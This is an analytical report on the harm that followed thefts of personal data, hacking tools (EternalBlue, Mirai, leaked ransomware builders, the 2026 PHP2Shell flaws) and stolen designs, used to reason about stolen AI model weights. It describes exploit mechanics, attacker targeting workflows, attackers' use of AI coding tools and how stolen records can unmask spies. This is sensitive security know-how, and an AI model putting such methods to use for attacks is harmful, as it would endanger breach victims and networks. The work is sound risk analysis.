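Finnish compensation awards give a rough monetary value for the victims' suffering. The State Treasury has paid victims €500, €1,000 or €1,500 for the distress of the attempted extortion. Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026) reports that the Insurance Court raised 11 of these awards by €500 in June and rejected 15 other appeals. If all 20,745 patients who did not pay received between €500 and €1,500, the total would be between €10 million and €31 million, at least a thousand times the most that patients could have paid in ransom. The State Treasury awards cover only the threat. An appeal court awarded one victim €7,000 in 2023, in a ruling that took account of the exposure of confidential patient information, according to teiss' *Thousands of Vastaamo leak victims seek higher compensation amid ongoing legal battle*. Vastaamo, which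 Finland's data protection authority fined €608,000, is bankrupt and unlikely to pay its patients much, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Finland* notes.

Some of the harm falls outside all of these awards. Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer for the victims, told the trial that people whose relatives had killed themselves after the leak had contacted her firm, according to a Finnish press report relayed in *Vastaamo victims' lawyer* (Dissent, 2024). The families' accounts, passed on by a lawyer, cannot establish what part the leak played in the deaths. Therapy notes can also expose people other than the patient. *Cybersecurity*, a review of risks in digital mental health, gives the example of an abuser whom a patient has named in a session.

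Claims of harm from the Muah.ai leak are much less certain. Muah.ai offers "uncensored" AI companions that play a lover or a therapist. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* reports that in September 2024 a hacker took 1.9 million email addresses, together with users' prompts for AI-generated images. The hacker told 404 Media, in *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*, that the hack had begun "mostly just" as curiosity. Many of the addresses appeared to contain real names, and many of the prompts described child abuse, so some users risked prison as well as embarrassment.

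Reports of extortion followed within days. Deccan Herald's *AI girlfriend site hacked, user fantasies stolen* traces the extortion claim to a single social media account. Two days after first publishing *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024), Malwarebytes updated it to add that nobody yet knew whether the blackmailers had seen the chats or only the addresses. Someone with only a list of addresses can send the same threat to everyone on it. Linklaters describes reports of blackmailers who contacted IT staff and asked for access to their employers' systems instead of money. If those reports are right, a leak of private chats could help someone steal from the victims' employers, and an AI developer's staff would be obvious targets. The supply of such material is growing. heise online's *Data leak at pornographic AI platform MyLovely.ai* describes data from about 106,000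 accounts that appeared on a darknet forum in 2026.

### Risk and anxiety as injuries

Most people caught in a breach never receive a threat, but they know a stranger has their data, and some worry about it for years. In *Risk and Anxiety*, the American legal scholars Solove and Citron (2018) argue that the increased risk of harm and the worry are themselves injuries, which begin the day people learn of the breach.

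American courts have mostly disagreed. To sue in a federal court, a person must show an injury that is concrete and either actual or imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists did not meet this standard by spending money to avoid government surveillance that they could not prove was happening. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to data breaches. In *Reilly v. Ceridian*, an appeals court dismissed the plaintiffs' fears as speculation about what an unknown thief might do. Another court dismissed a DSW customer's suit because nobody had yet misused that customer's data, although DSW's breach was one of the few that GAO linked to fraud.

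A minority of courts ruled the other way. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus*, the judges asked "Why else would hackers break into a store's database", if not to commit fraud sooner or later. That inference is sensible for a store, but it fails for the Impact Team, which wanted to close a website, and for the hacker who was curious about Muah.ai.

Solove and Citron's main reply is that the law already compensates people for similar injuries. People can win damages for distress alone when a website publishes intimate pictures of them, as the wrestler Hulk Hogan did when a jury awarded him $115 million over a sex video. They also point out that companies put a price on risk when they decide how much to spend on security, so judges could too. And people at higher risk may act differently now, for instance by putting off buying a house for fear that a thief has damaged their credit report.

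Solove and Citron's case is stronger for intimate data than for financial data. If fewer than 1 per cent of the people in a breach suffer fraud because of it, and the average victim loses about $300, the expected loss is under $3 a person. Across 100 million people, that could still total nearly $300 million, which supports their complaint that companies don't pay for harm spread thinly over many people. But it does not justify a large payment to any one person. The exposure itself hurt Vastaamo's patients, whether or not fraud followed, and Finnish authorities have paid for distress even where the patient sent no money.

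### What an intelligence service does with personal records

The US Office of Personnel Management keeps staff files for the federal government. Chinese hackers stole data from it on 21.5 million current and former officials, their spouses and job applicants, according to Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. The stolen data included fingerprints and health and financial records. Some files contained background checks for security clearances, which can cover a person's mental health, sexual history and relatives abroad.

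An intelligence service can use such files to find spies. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary explains how, though its author doubted that the damage would be great. CIA officers who pose as diplomats may have no State Department employment record. Suppose an embassy lists 200 diplomats, but a complete set of stolen files contains State Department records for only 188. The service could then follow the other 12 and treat the people they meet as suspected informants. Travel records make the method more precise because they show who was in which city when a suspected meeting took place.

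The files are also useful for recruitment. William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, said analysts could learn from merged breach data "who's got financial difficulties, who's got medical issues". Such people may be open to bribes or pressure. Evanina also confirmed that foreign services had "absolutely" used stolen data to unmask covert agents, according to *China and Russia cross-referencing OPM data, other hacks to out US spies*. Foreign Policy reports that American officials also believed China could study the successful applications and prepare its own agents to pass the same checks.

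It is hard to establish how much of this happened. Three former officials told Foreign Policy that from about 2013 Chinese operatives were quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries, in some cases as soon as they cleared passport control. The officials suspected that the operatives were using stolen data but had no conclusive proof. China also had other sources, including its own databases of flights and passengers and data its hackers had taken from Bangkok's airport. One of the worst losses of the period had a different cause. Between 2010 and about 2012, China killed or imprisoned dozens of CIA informants after finding a flaw in the system they used to send messages.

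Some of the damage does not depend on whether China ever used the files, because the owner of stolen information has to assume the worst. The CIA withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, according to a press report relayed by Dissent (2015) in *CIA Withdrew Officers From US Embassy In Beijing After OPM Breach*. The intelligence agencies also changed how they screened applicants.

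As far as outsiders can tell, the Equifax theft fits the same pattern. In February 2020 the United States charged four members of the Chinese military with the 2017 theft, which the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* describes as a three-month campaign. Barr, in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, grouped it with the thefts from the personnel office, the Marriott hotel chain and the health insurer Anthem, and said that such data "can feed" the creation of "intelligence targeting packages". He was describing a possible use, and an indictment is only an accusation. But credit files would complement personnel files well, because they show who is in debt.

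A government with such a collection has little reason to sell it, so a wave of fraud is unlikely to follow. Fraud would bring in little money by a state's standards, and it would warn the people in the files and help investigators trace the theft. However, Foreign Policy reports that hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security sometimes moonlighted as criminals, at least before Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign.

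The victims of espionage have their own reasons to keep quiet. American intelligence officials knew of the first intrusion into the personnel office in 2012, according to Foreign Policy, but the government did not disclose it until 2015. Criminal charges, from which the public might learn who was responsible, are rare. Barr said that the United States does not normally prosecute foreign soldiers and spies for traditional intelligence work, and that the Equifax case was an exception because the theft swept up civilians' data indiscriminately. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, called the personnel office breach "legitimate state espionage" and said that he would have done the same to China without hesitation, according to The Diplomat's *US Indicts 4 Members of Chinese Military for Equifax Data Breach* (2020).

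### How much silence proves

Whether quiet after a theft is reassuring depends on how likely it is that use would have shown by now. Call that chance *v*, and let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that the thief is using the material. If nothing has shown, then

**chance of use, given silence = p(1 − v) ÷ (1 − pv)**

A criminal has to advertise stolen cards or spend on them, and banks and researchers watch for both, so *v* might be 90 per cent. If *p* is one half, silence then lowers the chance of use from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. For an intelligence service, *v* might be 10 per cent, and silence lowers the chance only to 47 per cent. These inputs are invented, but no plausible change to them would make silence as strong evidence against use by a spy as it is against use by a criminal.

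Even when the thief is a criminal, the harm can take a long time to appear. The public saw no use of Vastaamo's stolen data for 22 months, so anyone who had judged the theft harmless after a year would have been wrong. Victims' shame can also keep *v* low, because a person blackmailed over an affair or a crime has good reason not to call the police.

The owner often doesn't know who the thief is, and silence then offers a clue to the thief's identity. If a criminal and a state were equally likely suspects at first, the same figures as before give a one-in-three chance that somebody is using the material despite the silence. If somebody is, there is a nine-in-ten chance that it is the state. The same reasoning applies to model weights, which a government could run on its own computers without selling a copy to anyone.

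## What happened after hacking tools leaked

A stolen hacking tool, unlike a stolen personal record, works for whoever runs it, as stolen model weights would. What happened after such tools leaked is fairly well documented, because security firms collect samples of malicious software and can often tell which ones share code. Some leaks contributed to billions of dollars in damage, while others led to almost no known harm.

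The most valuable hacking tools are exploits, code that uses a flaw in other software to do something the software's maker never intended. A flaw the maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Even after the maker releases a patch to fix the flaw, the exploit still works on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

### EternalBlue

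EternalBlue was a US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit for a flaw in an old Windows method of sharing files and printers over a network. An attacker could send a specially built message that made Windows overwrite part of its own memory, and could then run any program on the machine. The attacker needed no password, and the user did not have to click on anything. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft.

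In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA tools and tried to auction them, but it received almost no bids. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the files. In January 2017 it advertised a set of Windows tools. According to the *Post*, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers posted the Windows tools, including EternalBlue, for anyone to download.

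Criminals used them within days. The files also included DoublePulsar, a program that lets an attacker back into a machine after a break-in, and by 24 April the scanning firm BinaryEdge had counted more than 180,000 infected computers on the internet. By early May at the latest, another group was using both tools to install Adylkuzz, which made the victim's computer generate cryptocurrency for the attacker. Proofpoint, the security firm that found Adylkuzz, noted that it also blocked the route it had used to get in, which may have protected some victims from the attack that came next.

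WannaCry, a worm, or program that spreads between computers without human help, appeared on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that it infected over 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The attack slowed the same day, when the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the program checked before running. Once the address was active, new copies shut themselves down.

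NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), but its victims had no way to get their files back. The attackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent NotPetya to its users as a routine update. Inside each company, it spread using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from the memory of infected machines.

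### What the damage figures measure

Most estimates of WannaCry's global cost are guesses from models. Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risk for insurers, produced the best-known estimate, $4 billion, within days of the attack. In 2018 the British health department made a narrower estimate, that the attack had cost the National Health Service £92 million. Of that, £19 million was lost output and nearly all the rest was the cost of repairing computer systems. The attackers collected about $140,000 in ransom, so if Cyence was even roughly right, the damage was more than 20,000 times the ransom.

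The usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya is $10 billion, a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The magazine also listed the losses that six large victims had reported, from $870 million at the drug maker Merck to $129 million at the consumer goods company Reckitt Benckiser. These add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three quarters of the total would have to come from companies whose losses nobody has published. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva found that customers of the companies NotPetya hit lost about four times as much profit as those companies did, which makes a large total more plausible.

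### What the leak added

Neither total measures the harm from the leak alone, because each attack also needed unpatched machines and the attackers' own work. WannaCry allows something close to a before-and-after comparison. The security firm Symantec found almost identical versions of the program from February, March and April 2017, before its makers had added EternalBlue. Those versions spread with stolen passwords, and Symantec knew of only a handful of affected organisations. At one organisation, the program infected more than 100 computers within two minutes, so it was already dangerous inside a single network. EternalBlue added the ability to spread between unrelated networks.

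That ability depended on machines that were still unpatched two months after the patch came out. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had sent alerts about the flaw in March and April, and that every infected organisation could have protected itself with fairly simple steps. Nearly all the infected machines that the security firm Kaspersky saw ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. But even with owners patching at their usual pace, WannaCry probably would not have reached that scale if the Shadow Brokers had published nothing. Someone could have built a new exploit by studying the patch, but the group behind WannaCry, which the United States says worked for North Korea, had not done so by April.

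The leak mattered less to NotPetya. American prosecutors attribute the attack to a Russian military intelligence unit that they also blame for power cuts in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, before the leak. The unit gained access to M.E.Doc on its own. NotPetya stole passwords with a method adapted from Mimikatz, a free tool that a French programmer had published years earlier. An administrator's password stolen from one unpatched computer could give NotPetya access to patched computers too. Without the NSA exploits, it would probably have spread less widely, but it would still have been a serious attack.

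Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, was using a version of DoublePulsar, one of the leaked tools, by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec's best guess was that Buckeye had seen the NSA attack someone and rebuilt the tool from the traces. Symantec found Buckeye's version at a small number of targets in five places, including Belgium and Hong Kong. That secret copy led to a few known cases of spying, while the public release led to two worldwide outbreaks in ten weeks. Some of Buckeye's victims have surely gone unnoticed, since spies try to avoid detection, but a worm on the scale of WannaCry would have been noticed.

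### Malware code and its offspring

EternalBlue was a finished exploit. Other leaks have released malware's source code, which programmers can modify and build into a working program, or a builder, a tool that produces ready-to-use copies of the malware without any programming. The builders came into use fastest.

| Leak | What became public | First known reuse by others | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
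| Hacking Team, 5 July 2015 | 400 gigabytes: spyware code, emails, exploits for zero-days | Criminal exploit kits, 7–8 July | 2–3 days |
| Mirai, 30 September 2016 | Source code | Attack on the internet company Dyn, 21 October | 3 weeks |
| Babuk, June 2021 | Builder | Attacks on small victims, late June | Days |
| Babuk, early September 2021 | Source code | Rook ransomware, late November | About 12 weeks |
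| Conti, 1 March 2022 | Source code | Attacks on Russian organisations, by 9 April | Under 6 weeks |
| LockBit 3.0, 21 September 2022 | Builder | The Bl00dy ransomware gang, late September | About a week |

Mirai took over cheap internet-connected devices, such as cameras and home routers, by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. Its operators then used the devices to flood websites with traffic. In September 2016 they knocked the journalist Brian Krebs's site offline, and ten days later the main author posted the code on a hackers' forum, apparently so that having a copy would no longer identify the people who wrote it. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017), the fullest account, traces 1,028 distinct samples collected over seven months to 33 separate groups of control servers. The number of infected devices mostly stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in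 the weeks after the first outbreak, then peaked at about 600,000 in late November 2016, two months after the release.

The people who used the code varied widely in skill. One of those responsible for the Dyn attack, which made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for part of a day, was under 18 at the time. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker for hire, extended the code with an exploit for a router maintenance system. One of his attempts to recruit new devices cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany.

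Mirai's original creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but the code has stayed in use. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare recorded an attack of 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a Mirai-type botnet, compared with roughly 0.6 terabits per second in the attack on Krebs. In October 2026 operators of a Mirai botnet were experimenting with two new flaws in PHP, a programming language (Kovacs, 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*).

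Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Its leaked archive included working exploits for flaws in Adobe's Flash Player that Adobe did not know about. Criminals added the first exploit to their attack kits almost at once, and the security firm FireEye saw two Chinese espionage groups use it in the same week. Adobe had repaired that flaw by 8 July and two others within ten days. The spyware code was harder to use and took longer to reappear. In 2020, years after the leak, Kaspersky described MosaicRegressor, espionage software whose makers had adapted code from the archive. It hid in the firmware that starts a computer, where it survives the replacement of the hard drive. Kaspersky linked the campaign to several dozen victims, including diplomats and charity workers.

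The ransomware leaks mostly helped people who could already break into networks but could not write good encryption software. SentinelLabs, a security research group, reported in 2023 that ten ransomware families had borrowed Babuk's code for attacks on VMware servers, each of which can run dozens of a company's virtual computers. Few criminals had the skill to write that code themselves. Some borrowers were careless, including one known as Tortilla, which used the same key for every victim. After Dutch police arrested its operator, investigators could release a tool that unlocked all the victims' files.

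Using LockBit's leaked builder took even less skill. A LockBit developer who had fallen out with the gang probably leaked it. A year later, Kaspersky examined 396 LockBit samples and found that the leaked builder had produced 312 of them. Many had settings close to the defaults, which Kaspersky attributed to haste or laziness, and 77 did not mention LockBit in the ransom note.

The number of ransomware strains built from leaked code is a poor measure of how much harm the leaks added, because many of these criminals would otherwise have rented ransomware from a gang. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated ransom payments at about $980 million in 2021, $570 million in 2022 and $1.1 billion in 2023. Payments fell in 2022, when the Conti and LockBit leaks happened, and reached a record the next year. The leaks' effect is hard to isolate because other things were changing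 at the same time, including police raids, the war in Ukraine and victims' growing refusal to pay. Akira, Conti's most successful heir, had taken about $244 million by September 2025, according to the FBI and its partners. Its early code resembled Conti's, but investigators also suspect that former Conti members run the gang, and they would not have needed a leak to get the code.

### Leaks that came to little

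In December 2020 FireEye announced that hackers had stolen the tools its staff used to test clients' defences. The theft was part of the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which the United States attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The same day, FireEye published more than 300 ways to detect the tools and said it had seen no sign that anyone had used them. No attack since then is publicly known to have relied on them.

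There are at least three reasons for that. The tools exploited only flaws that already had patches. The thieves never published the files, so criminals did not get them. And an intelligence service able to slip a back door into an update that up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed would gain little from a security firm's testing tools. The stolen tools added almost nothing to the harm the thieves could already do, though the thieves could not have known this until they had looked at them.

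WikiLeaks published far more sensitive material in March 2017, when it began to release files on the hacking tools of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). An internal CIA review later called it the largest data loss in the agency's history. WikiLeaks published documents about the tools but held back most of the working code. It did release the code for Hive, a system for controlling infected machines, in November 2017. Five years passed before the Chinese security firm 360 Netlab caught a copy that someone outside the CIA had modified. The leak badly damaged the CIA, which had to assume that its methods were known, but no one has traced much harm to the public.

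Even among the Shadow Brokers' files, only two or three exploits went on to cause widespread trouble. Microsoft said on the day of the April release that most of the Windows exploits in it targeted flaws it had already patched, and that the other three did not work on any version it still supported. The size of the archive was a poor guide to the harm it would cause.

### How leaked tools lose their value

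The value of an exploit falls quickly once the software's maker learns of the flaw, but it may never reach zero. Owners of important, well-run systems install patches within days or weeks, so the remaining victims are people who patch late or have equipment that nobody maintains. In May 2019, two years after WannaCry, the security firm ESET reported that nearly a million machines still exposed the old Windows file-sharing protocol to the internet, though not all of them were unpatched. Government hackers also use old flaws. A warning from American agencies and their allies, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), names eight flaws among the hackers' targets, four of which date from 2016 or earlier.

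Leaks also help defenders, who download the same files as the attackers. They can use the files to write signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise a particular program. Signatures stop unskilled users first, because an attacker who can program will change the code until the signature no longer matches, while someone who only runs a leaked builder often will not. Patches have no effect on ransomware code itself, because an intruder who is already inside a system can encrypt files without exploiting a flaw. This is why Babuk's code could still be useful two years after it leaked. Developers cannot patch a stolen AI model either, although newer models will overtake it.

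Zero-days can also lose their value without a leak, if somebody else finds the same flaw and reports it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits and the flaws behind them, gathered between 2002 and 2016. An exploit survived for 6.9 years on average after its flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile.

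If that rate held steady, the chance that an outsider would have disclosed a flaw kept secret for five years, as EternalBlue's was, is

**1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25**

On this figure, a stolen exploit usually gives the thief something that no one else was about to find. In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated a higher rate of rediscovery from more than 4,000 flaws in browsers and other widely used software. By their estimate, 15 to 20 per cent of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year, which implies 56 to 67 per cent within five years. The two studies looked at different things. Ablon and Bogart's exploits came from experts who had reason to choose obscure flaws, and they could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. A spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet would not appear in their data, so the true rate of rediscovery is higher by an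 unknown amount.

Both estimates also predate AI models that search code for flaws. These models have probably made rediscoveries like the PHP case much more common.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP2Shell is a pair of serious flaws in PHP, which runs about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws let attackers run commands on a server without logging in. An outside security audit found one of them in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the developers could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws after work with AI tools had shown how to exploit them. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

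The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, planned to give large hosting companies the patch in secret before it told the public. But two days before the release, rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit working. Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard published files containing the patch. The foundation complained that this let attackers study the patch before most users could install it. The foundation released the patch later that day. Hundreds of websites had already gone offline as a precaution (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*).

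One of Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) logged an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Amazon could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaws, according to Riley (2026) in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. After the patch came out, Cloudflare saw attempts rise from tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes to millions by the end of the day. But on 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

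By 28 October, a week after the patch, the security firm GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempted attacks from 414 internet addresses. Only two had succeeded, both from the same address and against GreyNoise's own decoys. By the next day, the firm's count of successes had risen to at least six.

The main difference from EternalBlue is that the Shadow Brokers published a finished exploit that worked on a great many nearly identical Windows machines, while in October 2026 the public had a video, a patch and numerous amateur attempts at an exploit, many written with AI. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria judged that none of the public exploits worked, and that Calif and Trail of Bits were keeping theirs private. PHP servers also differ from one another, so an exploit has to be tailored to each kind. Leaking the knowledge that a flaw exists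 is much less dangerous than leaking a tool that exploits it, at least while it is hard to build the tool from that knowledge.

One capable attacker carried out its campaign in days, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The Israeli security firm Dream recovered files from the campaign and attributes it to a Chinese group. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the attackers searched for internet-facing firewalls of one make and found about 19,000, of which about 5,000 revealed their software version. Of these, they kept the 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a version their exploit could handle. They then ran the exploit automatically against all 240, together with a second exploit for a Linux flaw known since May, which gave them full control.

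The attackers succeeded against 24 or 25 machines (accounts differ), about one target in ten. On 22 of the firewalls they only left a hidden way back in, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). They concentrated on the others, which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and took passwords, private keys and a full list of its users. Dream believes they probably still have access. The evidence comes from one company, which has not named the firewall's maker or the victim. It found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the attackers' machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It also thought the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested the use of AI, but neither finding shows how much of the exploit the models wrote.

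Those firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30, a version too old to receive the official patch. Cisco's security researchers estimate that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never get one. The first patch also failed to close one flaw fully, and PHP fixed it on 19 November along with six other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw emerged four days later and reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

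By 3 December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the industry had overreacted. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, the journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) attributes the lack of mass break-ins to the secret distribution of patches and to luck, since the flaws were so hard to use. Calif lost only a video of its working exploit. If it had lost the exploit itself, neither the secret patching nor the luck would have helped much.

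## What thieves gained from stolen designs and trade secrets

A stolen exploit works as soon as somebody runs it, but a thief who steals the design for a computer chip or a bomb still has to find the materials, train workers and build it. The thief may therefore gain much less from the design than the owner spent on it. Companies and spy agencies seldom let outsiders check how much thieves gained, so the best evidence comes from states whose archives opened after they collapsed.

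### East Germany's stolen technology

Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, so East Germany stole much of what it could not buy. The Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, recruited informants in Western companies and universities. Stasi staff recorded the arrival date, informant number and keywords for each item they delivered. The database, which survived the regime, lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989. The typical informant delivered four, while one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344.

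Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to estimate what the spying was worth. Their earlier working paper with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method in detail. They used the keywords to match items to 16 industries. About two thirds of the 151,627 items that fitted at least one industry concerned computers and electronics. For each industry in East and West Germany, they then calculated total factor productivity, a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. They tested whether industries that had received more stolen information over three years, relative to their output, closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They controlled for each industry's usual rate of progress, events that affected the whole economy in a given year, patent applications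 on both sides and the size of the gap at the start.

Those industries did close more of the productivity gap with West Germany. In the 2017 version of the paper, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) lowered the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7 per cent over three years.

The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make the spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tried to correct for this in two ways. They predicted the flow of information from the posts that informants already held in 1970, which the Stasi could not have chosen in response to later events. They also looked at industries that lost productive informants, many of whom had probably left only because they retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. When they repeated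 the calculation for 18 other countries, which received nothing from the Stasi, they found no overall effect. The result still depends on only 16 industries over two decades.

The published article concludes that, without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses this as productivity about 15 per cent higher with the spying than without, and puts the gain at roughly €10 billion a year. The 2017 working paper implied a ratio only about 6 per cent lower without the spying and a gain of €4.6 billion in 1988. Both versions of the paper use the same archive, so the size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on modelling choices. Even by the larger estimate, East Germany remained far behind. On the 2017 figures, its productivity in 1989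 was about 35 per cent of West Germany's, and a ratio 13.3 per cent lower would be about 30 per cent.

Most of the gain came from very few items. Stasi evaluators graded about 40 per cent of incoming items and marked only 2.8 per cent of the graded ones "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while items graded "valuable" or "average" had no detectable effect. Oddly, low-graded items also seemed to help, so either the grades or the estimates are noisy.

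The gains were also largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the Western level. The quarter of cases furthest behind showed no clear gain, presumably because engineers there were less able to use what they received. Electronics, the Stasi's main target, was one of the weak industries. West German electronics was 4.8 times as productive as East German electronics in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. The 1989 figure would have been 6.6 times without the spying, according to the 2017 model.

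In November 1986 the Stasi received a request on behalf of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, as part of an effort to copy it. Informants delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a sample in June and the production technology in September. The database describes the request as partly fulfilled.

According to *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais 2008), the historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the same files, concluded that the spying was mostly futile as a way to overtake the West and that East Germany should have put the money into innovation. Her conclusion can be reconciled with the productivity figures. Meyersson himself, in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

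One reason is that copying seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with a drop in patenting equal to about half the East German average, while West German patenting did not change. Patents are an imperfect measure, because an engineer who spends a year copying an American computer has learned something but has nothing new to patent. Still, the finding matches what Macrakis saw in the files.

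The last head of the Stasi's foreign branch told a parliamentary committee that the branch's yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. That is a tiny fraction of any estimate of the benefit from the spying, but it leaves out what factories spent on turning the information into products.

### The atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States was about to test, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Soviet designers were already working on a bomb of their own, but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. They tested their copy in 1949, after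 four years of work, which was slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

Historians can only roughly estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports the view of David Holloway, a leading historian of the project, that the stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from it. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions estimates of about two years. These figures are informed guesses about how quickly good physicists would have found the same answers, because nobody can rerun the project without the spies.

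The Soviet Union had good physicists. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says they could have continued work on an atomic bomb without the stolen intelligence, though he thinks progress would have been slower. By 1941, two of them had already calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of the right material.

The first atomic secrets to reach Moscow had no effect for a year. A British report that judged a bomb feasible arrived by October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb project, first saw the report in late 1942. The project then stayed small until August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Stalin gave the project top priority for the country's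 resources.

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get uranium for its atomic project. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, and Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That is comparable to the time historians think espionage saved, though the uranium saved time at only one stage of the work. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them finding and mining uranium.

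Kurchatov called the stolen information a source of "very important guidelines". Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb's design, said that Fuchs's data "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because the team had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. Khariton may have played down the help to protect his reputation, but the two statements are compatible. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that Fuchs's information gave the Soviet team the confidence to drop some of the alternatives that the Americans had pursued in parallel. It did not show them how to cast large blocks of explosive without flaws, or how to set them off at the same instant. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the new weapons laboratory, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

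### What the plans leave out

Much of what the Soviet team had to work out for itself was tacit knowledge, which *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most people who can do it could not write instructions that would let somebody else do it at the first attempt.

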